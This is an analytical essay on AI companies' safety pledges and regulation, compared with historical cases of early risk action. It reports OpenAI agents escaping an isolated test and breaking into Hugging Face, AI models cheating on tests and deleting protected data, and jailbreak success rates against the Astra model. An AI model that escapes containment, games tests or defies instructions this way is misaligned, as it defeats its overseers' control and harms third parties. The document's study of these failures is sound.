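In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet its safety requirements for them. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely copied from the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic's model at the time, Claude 2, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 mostly undefined because it expected any detailed rules written so early to be wrong.

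The test for self-copying was unusually specific. Anthropic would give the model tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, such as building a fake version of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it set off the alarm if it passed half the tasks. A model that succeeded on only 7 percent of its tries would pass about half of them:

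1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 52 percent.

Anthropic also left a margin for error. It aimed to set its alarms to go off at about a sixth of the computing power at which a model would become dangerous, counting better training methods as extra computing power. It would test again after every fourfold increase. A model just below the alarm level in one test would therefore be at most about two thirds of the way to the danger level at the next.

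Anthropic's policy required it to stop training and investigate if a warning threshold was reached before the safeguards were ready. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees had no financial stake in the company.

Anthropic gave up much of this precision before it abandoned the pledge. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold margin and replaced the fixed tests with a general argument that a model was still far from the threshold. It also stopped treating signs of self-copying as an automatic trigger. It said that specific tests quickly went out of date and that the science wasn't good enough to determine how large the margin should be. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the promise not to train or deploy models capable of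 catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Two months later the company applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time and narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company said such insiders mattered little to the dangers in question.

The company dropped the pledge in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

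Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. It thought that one company might be unable to meet the requirements for later levels alone. The research organisation RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes the company as also blaming "heightened competition".

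The company mainly argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. Suppose, with invented figures, that three companies each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 6 percent. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 4 percent. Stopping increases the total risk only if losing that company's research and influence raises each rival's risk above 3 percent. That could happen, but it is a large effect to assume, and a company that wants to keep building has an interest in assuming it.

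Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

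The reply is right that Anthropic never gave up the power to amend the policy. But the emergency exception in the 2023 version was narrow. It covered cases such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have used it only after consulting governments. Ordinary competition from other American companies is a very different situation. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had forced the company to pause, and also acknowledges that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, hadn't yet arisen.

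The pledge had some effect. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The British government had asked AI companies to publish safety policies before a summit in November 2023, so some of these frameworks would probably have appeared anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws now require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic did voluntarily in 2023.

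### A delay that no rule required

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some cases. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, commits it to a delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if all its competitors can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is when a pledge to pause would matter most. The company says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

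Even these promises need a definition of "highly capable", and Anthropic has revised its definition twice since February. The definition partly requires AI progress to be twice as fast as before, probably because AI is doing much of the research. If ordinary progress made models 9 times more powerful in a year, counting both computing power and better methods, double speed would make them 81 times more powerful. In July Anthropic decided that the threshold isn't met if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. So if human research slowed to half its old rate and AI brought the total back to normal, AI would be responsible for half of all progress without the threshold being met. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

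On 30 November 2026, nine months after it dropped the pledge, Anthropic announced a pause anyway. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company stopped the general release of new frontier models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research later ones. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the pause was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger, and that holding models back had led to "costly delays".

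The cost may have been smaller than that sounds. Anthropic had sold shares to the public only 11 days earlier, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't think a six-week pause would ruin the company.

This is good evidence that a company will accept some delay without a binding rule. It doesn't show that Anthropic would have kept its original pledge, because it chose the length of this delay. The 2023 policy would have required it to wait until the missing safeguards were ready, however long that took.

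Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He asks for laws that require testing, place evaluators inside companies and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that when Anthropic races to set an example on safety, it also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He thinks the example it sets is still "woefully inadequate".

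Anthropic has replaced its strictest commitments with public goals, and it grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal method that could find ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026, nearly three months early. This goal was easier to measure than "adequate safeguards", but the only penalty for missing it would have been some embarrassment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes another goal, a set of policy proposals on the speed of AI development.

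### The first model that OpenAI rated Critical

In December 2023 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity. It rated each model both before and after counting safeguards. Only models rated "high" or lower after safeguards could "be developed further", and OpenAI could release only those rated "medium" or lower.

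OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025 and stopped rating the risk that remained after safeguards. A Critical model now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, during development and before release. OpenAI would halt development until it had specified such safeguards. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar protections. The 2023 rules would have barred OpenAI from releasing a model whose risk safeguards had reduced only from critical to high. The 2025 rules allow it if OpenAI judges the remaining risk small enough.

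In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for a different model, Astra.

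OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), moved resources to safety. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that Astra was the company's first Critical model and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model within days but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

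The evidence for the rating was strong. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer. It is harder to assess whether the safeguards were sufficient, because OpenAI's framework doesn't give a maximum acceptable chance of someone getting past them. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who tried 20 of them would have an 83 percent chance of getting at least one past the model. The real chance of success is lower because OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring.

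The framework certainly affected what OpenAI did, by giving staff a threshold to test for and requiring protection during training, when a model can do harm before any customer has used it. But OpenAI might have done much of this anyway after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the break-in and Astra's test results as joint reasons for the slowdown, and *Path to Astra* describes the two-week pause as a response to the break-in. The framework probably influenced OpenAI's choice of safeguards more than its decision to pause.

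OpenAI paused again in September, and this time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It also gave up the planned release of Astra's successor, which had done worse in safety tests. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause did real harm to OpenAI's competitive position, as Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports.

### A law about uses, amended for models

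The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, classified AI systems mainly by their "intended purpose". It would ban a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or marking exams. This approach suited programs built for one task. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and the model behind it could write a poem, sort job applications or mark an exam.

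In 2023 the European Parliament pushed for rules on the models themselves, while France, Germany and Italy wanted self-regulation by companies. That December, negotiators agreed that anyone who provides a general-purpose model in the EU must document it. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power for only four months, so it is too early to tell how firmly it will use it.

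The law has the clearest trigger of the four texts. It presumes that a model belongs in the powerful group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company can count these operations and can't easily dispute what the count means. But the count measures the effort that went into training, not how dangerous the model is. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, a rate Anthropic uses as an example, after three years a developer could match a model at the threshold with a 27th of the computing power. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can also add models below it to the group.

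The rules for high-risk uses, which formed the core of the original draft, have taken longer. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028. It can already enforce the rules its drafters hadn't thought of in 2021, but it can't yet enforce these.

### When revising a plan is good planning

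The four texts differ in who could change them and in how much their authors stood to lose by keeping them.

| | Who could change it | What it costs to keep | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI | Ending its own attempt to build AGI | A probability that nobody can measure |
| Anthropic's pledge | Anthropic's board, after consulting trustees | A pause of unknown length while rivals continue | Specific tests at first, later a judgement |
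| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Weeks of delay and limits on some features | Abilities that experts can test |
| EU AI Act | The EU's lawmakers; the Commission can adjust the trigger for models | Testing, documents and possible fines | 10²⁵ operations, or a listed use |

OpenAI kept the framework that delayed it by some weeks, though only after loosening it. Two other promises could have made a company lose its place in the race. Anthropic withdrew one of them, and OpenAI stopped mentioning the other. Four texts are too few to prove that the size of the sacrifice was the reason for the difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if it was.

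The companies' defenders say that anyone who writes rules for a technology nobody has seen should expect to revise them. Collingridge would have agreed, since he favoured decisions that people can easily correct. Altman gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that OpenAI at first thought too risky to release in full. He now calls that worry misplaced, and says it led the company to release models gradually and learn from each one. The AI Act also needed revision, because otherwise it would not have covered general-purpose models, the most important development in AI.

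The defence is convincing for some of the changes. Nobody in 2023 knew how hard it would be to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic's fixed tests would probably have become useless within a year or two. The defence is less convincing for dropping the pledge, which Anthropic made knowing that it had competitors and that governments might do nothing. The difficulty of testing was also a reason to keep the pledge. After Asilomar, the NIH relaxed its rules as evidence of safety built up, but Anthropic dropped its pledge when it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low. To its credit, it did apply its ASL-3 safeguards in cases of doubt.

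Who makes the revision also matters. The EU's lawmakers changed their text in public, against opposition, and the companies that have to pay for compliance had no vote. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who decided whether to loosen a promise worked for the company that would benefit. They may have decided well, but outsiders have little reason to rely on the next promise. A rival that thinks a company is only 30 percent likely to pause has no good reason to slow down in return.

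If companies expect to be called liars whenever they revise a commitment, they will write commitments too vague to break. It would be more useful for critics to ask companies to state in advance which facts would justify a change, and to let someone outside the company decide whether those facts have appeared. Anthropic's first policy partly did this with its emergency exception, but it left the decision to the company's own board.

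Both companies now want common rules, which would make a promise easier to keep. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that no developer should pass certain capability thresholds without showing that its safeguards are sufficient. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and asked every leading developer to promise the same.

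They favour perplexity as the trigger. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely pieces. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the logarithm of perplexity for the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, or perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.5 if he used natural logarithms. He thinks new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, though he doesn't know what they would be.

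Perplexity is much easier to measure than a rival's chance of building AGI. But each company tests on different data, and later training can make a model far more capable without changing the perplexity measured during pretraining. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measures, which the companies would have to agree on before a model reached the limit.

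## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases. The entries about effects are estimates, and those in the last column are the least certain.

| Case | Lead time | Was the prediction right? | Feedback | Who had to cooperate | Effect on timing | Effect on character | What would probably have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons | 11 years for the patent, 6 or less for the rest | Yes about the bomb and the arms race, no about Germany's progress | Little | A few laboratories, then rival governments | Perhaps a short delay for Germany | Earlier secrecy, no international control | A bomb at about the same time |
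| Antibiotic resistance | None to more than 20 years, depending on what counts as the start | Mostly | Yes, but slow | Millions of patients, doctors and farmers | Perhaps a slower spread | Prescription rules, with an exception for farms | British rules some years later |
| Recombinant DNA | Almost none | No, the danger was tiny | Yes | One small field and its main funder | Some research delayed by up to about two years | Safer laboratories, rules that could loosen | Safer habits, but later |
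| Quantum computers | 32 years or more | The mathematics is right, but the machine doesn't exist yet | Yes on the new codes, none from a full attack | A standards body, then almost everyone | New codes some years earlier | Codes that survived public testing | The same work, started later |
| Mirror life | Perhaps 10 to 30 years | Unknown | Some, from single molecules | A few specialists and funders | None yet | Some scientists gave up the goal | No mirror bacteria by 2026 |
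| AI safety research | About 5 to 18 years | Several predictions were, but the gravest is untested | Yes for experiments, little for theory | A few researchers and funders | AI perhaps one to three years sooner | Training on human preferences, people ready to supervise models | The same training method a few years later |
| Rules and promises about AI | Mostly under 3 years | Partly, but thresholds were hard to test | Yes | Competing companies, and lawmakers | Delays of weeks | Safeguards, testing and new laws | Some of the same policies and pauses |

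No one can show that early action delayed a dangerous technology by more than about two years in any of these cases. The largest effect on timing may be that people worried about AI brought it one to three years closer. Effects on character look more common, partly because they are easier to see. A historian can point to a law or a safety rule, but can only guess when a technology would otherwise have arrived.

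Quantum computers and mirror life have the longest lead times, and nobody knows yet how either will turn out. In the cases whose outcomes we know, people mostly acted with little time to spare. The table is therefore least informative about long-range planning, such as planning in 2026 for AI that arrives in 2040.

### A survey of twenty leads

In April 2020 AI Impacts published the results of a search for more cases of early action. The group searched the internet, asked friends and colleagues, and offered a reward for promising leads. One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about 30 minutes on each of 20 leads and scored it from 0 to 10 on seven features. Six of the features were Berger's, and the seventh was the severity of the threat. A high score means a case resembles early work that looks unpromising, whether or not the work succeeded.

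The number of years in advance had a weight of 20, lack of feedback 10, complexity of the prediction 5, and novelty 3. Severity, lack of scientific concern and specificity of the solution had 2 each. The weights add up to 44, so lead time and feedback make up about two thirds of every score. An action with no lead time still got 2.75 out of 10 for that feature, and one taken 20 years ahead got 9.6. The difference adds

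(9.6 − 2.75) × 20/44 = 3.1 points

to the total, which is twice the gap between Szilárd and Asilomar.

| Case | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Leó Szilárd | 7.24 |
| Antibiotic resistance | 7.11 |
| Open Quantum Safe | 6.80 |
| *The Population Bomb* | 5.99 |
| Asilomar | 5.70 (5.6 in the survey's text) |
| Hurricane Katrina | 4.18 |
| The missile gap | 3.22 |

*The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's book about overpopulation, made wrong predictions but scored higher than Asilomar. In the case of the missile gap, the American fear in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, people acted only once they thought the problem had arrived.

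The order of the top few cases means very little. Korzekwa also gave each case a low and a high estimate, and the high estimate was on average 80 percent above the low one. More than half of the cases had a high estimate above Szilárd's score. In addition, the figure for antibiotic resistance relies on the mistaken date for the first resistant bacteria.

AI Impacts found no clear example of people acting decades ahead on a severe, complex problem without feedback, wider scientific concern or experience of anything similar. This is weak evidence against early work on AI, because the search also found hardly any clear failures of that kind, which is consistent with successes being rare because few people have tried. But a search of half an hour per case will mostly find attempts that others have already written about, and a failed attempt may leave little to find.

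Nearly every case also had some feedback. The average score for lack of feedback was 3.8, and no case scored above 7. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes. Switzerland, which built mountain defences called the National Redoubt, could learn from other countries' wars which weapons and tactics worked.

AI Impacts offers two interpretations of this finding. The first is that feedback is common, so people preparing for advanced AI should expect some too. A danger that looks new often resembles an older one. Grace, for example, compares the release of an engineered organism to the arrival of a species from another continent. The second is that AI is unusual, because people may get only one chance to keep control of a system more capable than they are.

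Both readings seem right, but about different dangers. Since 2020, AI models have cheated on tests and deleted data they were told to leave alone. Researchers have learned from these failures, but they don't know whether a far more capable system would fail in the same ways. Switzerland could learn from a war without fighting in it, but if one country lost control of a superintelligent system, the others might not have time to learn from the mistake.

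### Why famous cases mislead

Carl Shulman noted that many of the cases listed in Muehlhauser and Sinick's post are famous only because somebody was prescient or had a large effect. A longer list wouldn't solve this problem. As an invented example, suppose 100 scientists warn of a distant danger and 10 of them are right. If historians remember 8 of those 10 but only 5 of the other 90, a list taken from history books will contain 13 warnings, and 62 percent of them will be correct, compared with 10 percent of all the warnings made.

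AI Impacts calls H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs a moderately good case of early action on a risk, though it isn't clear that Wells wanted to prevent anything. The bombs in the novel were small and burned indefinitely, unlike any real weapon. People remember the book because atomic bombs were later built, and few remember the novels about weapons that nobody built.

The bias can also work in the other direction, because a danger prevented early may leave little to remember, and the warning may look like a false alarm. Sinick also left out many ordinary plans that work. Readers of his post suggested mortgages, retirement savings and buildings that take more than ten years to finish, but he excluded these because the planners had clear precedents to follow. Excluding them makes sense in a study meant to inform decisions about AI, but it makes long-range planning in general look harder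 than it is.

Another reader suggested the naval ram, a failure that few people remember. For about 30 years, all the major navies treated it as a main weapon of their battleships, but it almost never sank an enemy ironclad in wartime. Several ships rammed others from their own navy in peacetime.

One reader of MIRI's 2013 findings proposed a remedy: choose a subject and study every long-term prediction in it, such as the first 100 studies that a database search returns. Tetlock did something similar with his fixed list of possible nuclear powers. This is harder for early actions, because no database lists all the letters and meetings that had no effect.

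Shulman suggested looking for systematic differences between the successes and the failures. This is safer than counting successes, but it has a similar weakness. If people remember mainly the dramatic failures, the failures on the list will differ from the successes for that reason alone.

### When scientists and companies restrain themselves

In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, published in 2021 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Loke looked for differences of this kind. Loke defines self-governance as private groups coordinating, with very little government involvement, to deal with a problem that has no obvious connection to profit.

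Loke spent one to two hours on each of 20 leads and scored them on whether private groups led the effort, whether it concerned harm to outsiders, and whether it involved technology. Seven seemed similar enough to AI, but Loke dropped one for lack of information. The remaining six were the physicists' secrecy campaign of 1939–40, Asilomar, and efforts by biology journals, synthetic biologists, makers of synthetic DNA, and nanotechnology companies. Loke judged the first two the most successful.

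Five factors seemed to make self-governance more likely:

- people find the danger vivid and plausible
- the government may step in if they do nothing
- the field is small
- gatekeepers, such as journals or large customers, support the effort
- scientists with strong reputations support it

The DNA makers show how several of these can work together. A customer might order the DNA sequence for part of a dangerous virus. Four companies controlled 80 percent of the market, so few people had to agree. Large drug companies, which bought a lot of DNA and had reputations to protect, pressed the makers to screen orders and customers. The US government later issued a standard that was weaker than either of the two the companies had written.

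By contrast, the nanotechnology companies faced a danger that was harder to picture, the synthetic biologists had no gatekeeper behind them, and both efforts failed. But no single factor was decisive. The physicists of 1939 weren't trying to avoid regulation, and Asilomar succeeded even though James Watson and other famous scientists opposed its recommendations.

Somebody tried to organise restraint in all six cases, so comparing them can't show why people try in some fields and not in others, and adding more cases of the same kind wouldn't help. The comparison gives better evidence about which attempts succeed once they have begun. However, the study counts an attempt as a success if people adopted the rules, whether or not the rules prevented harm. Asilomar counts as a success, for example, although the danger was almost non-existent. Loke acknowledges that there are only six cases and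 that many of them come from biotechnology.

If a vivid danger matters so much, someone who acts ten years ahead has a serious problem, because the danger won't be vivid yet. Loke suggests working out in advance which events would alarm people, so that planners are ready to use the opportunity. Planners who do this need general capacity, in the form of contacts and draft proposals, but they don't need to predict when such an event will happen.

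### Four technologies that people want to copy

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. Altman, for example, had suggested an agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

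Vermeer thinks rules for a technology work best when the people involved agree on its dangers and how they want to use it, and when there are physical things to control. Uranium, for example, is easier to track than an idea. He also thinks governments and private organisations need to work together.

Encryption is his main example of failure. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) tried and failed to stop another government agency from funding cryptography research. It then warned an engineering society that a conference on the subject would break arms export rules. After congressional hearings, the NSA began to discuss the problem openly with academics, and they agreed on a limited review of research. That agreement broke down as banks and online shops began to need strong encryption, and the government gave up most of its export controls within a few years of 1996.

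The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway. Engineers also built weak versions into some standards so that companies could sell their products abroad. As late as 2023, researchers found security holes linked to this practice in a radio system that emergency services use.

The switch to quantum-resistant codes has gone much better so far than the earlier case, although both involve the same technology and some of the same agencies. In the earlier case the government was keeping people from something they wanted, whereas NIST offered them a replacement that protects their own data. Early planners may do better if they can supply something useful instead of trying to withhold it.

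Withholding knowledge for long is also hard. In MIRI's 2013 summary, Sinick says hiding a discovery rarely delays progress much, because other people soon find the same thing. Google's secret attack on elliptic-curve cryptography fits this, since a similar method soon became public. The American measurement of graphite in 1940 may be an exception.

Vermeer also compares two calls for a moratorium. The biologists of 1974 were a small group who agreed that the danger deserved attention, and they kept to questions of safety. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. Developers ignored it, including many who had signed. Vermeer attributes this to a lack of agreement about the risks, but competition surely mattered too, because a company that paused would have fallen behind.

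He thought the outcome might be different after an incident that made the public aware of catastrophic risks. OpenAI's pause after its agents broke into Hugging Face gives this some support. But the pause was one company's decision and lasted only weeks.

Vermeer's advice depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be and how hard it is to build. If it is dangerous and requires expensive hardware that governments can monitor, he thinks parts of the system for governing nuclear technology could be useful. If it poses very little risk, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but easy to build, he prefers something like the rules for genetic engineering, which grew out of researchers' shared norms.

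The last recommendation is the least convincing. Vermeer himself describes a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had created the first gene-edited babies, against his country's rules. Other researchers had known and hadn't stopped him. Shared norms are weakest when one person can act alone, which would be the main problem with dangerous AI that is easy to build.

### Five patterns and the cases that fit them worst

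Five features might explain why some early efforts achieve more than others: feedback, a small field, a single gatekeeper, a visible danger and restraint that requires little sacrifice. Seven cases are too few to show which matters most, because five features that can each be present or absent combine in 32 ways. The features also tend to occur together. The biologists at Asilomar had a small field, one main funder and a moratorium that delayed their work by only months. But a case that goes against a pattern can help show where the pattern doesn't hold.

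Feedback helped the cryptographers discard weak codes before anyone relied on them, and it let the biologists relax their rules. Antibiotic resistance fits this pattern least well. Doctors could see resistance spreading in hospitals, but Britain still allowed penicillin in animal feed, and an official review didn't recommend a partial ban until 16 years later.

Some of the feedback was also falsely reassuring. In 1948, according to Stewart, the bacteriologist Amalia Voureka made resistant bacteria sensitive to penicillin again by mixing them with sensitive ones. She thought people should therefore reconsider the claim that all staphylococci would soon be resistant. Stewart believes that even slow feedback was enough for governments to avoid the worst for several decades. That may be true, but feedback works much better when the people who receive it can act on it and want to. A cryptographer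 who breaks a code can stop recommending it at once, while a farmer who makes money from antibiotics has very little reason to act on figures from a hospital.

A small field makes it easier to reach agreement, as it did at Asilomar and among the scientists who warned about mirror life. The promises of AI companies fit this pattern least well. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and their leaders know one another, yet Anthropic dropped its pledge partly because rivals were still racing. A small field also gives each member more power to block an agreement. In 1939 Joliot-Curie's refusal was enough to end Szilárd's plan.

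A gatekeeper can make up for the large number of people in a field, as NIST did when it chose the new codes. Mirror life is an exception, because scientists have held back although no single funder, journal or government controls the research. It is a weak exception, since nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. A gatekeeper can also grant access, as the British Parliament did for farmers in 1953.

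People often act once they can see a danger. American physicists had resisted secrecy in peacetime but accepted it after war broke out in Europe. The plans for international control of atomic weapons fit this pattern least well. The danger was obvious after Hiroshima, but the negotiations failed, and each government took the danger as a reason to have the bomb itself. The cryptographers, by contrast, started work on a danger that nobody has yet seen.

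How much they stood to lose by holding back seems to explain a lot about what both the mirror-life scientists and the AI companies did. But the change to quantum-resistant codes is expensive and is still going ahead, though slowly. US government agencies are willing to pay for it, even though the machine they are preparing for may be decades away, because the new codes protect their own secrets. Unlike some of the scientists, the agencies aren't giving up a goal.

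Patients who take antibiotics they don't need are in the opposite position, since they would give up little by abstaining, but doing so would mostly help strangers. So the size of the sacrifice may matter less than whether the people who make it also benefit. An AI company that pauses alone makes the whole sacrifice but shares the benefit with everyone, and that benefit may be small if its rivals carry on.
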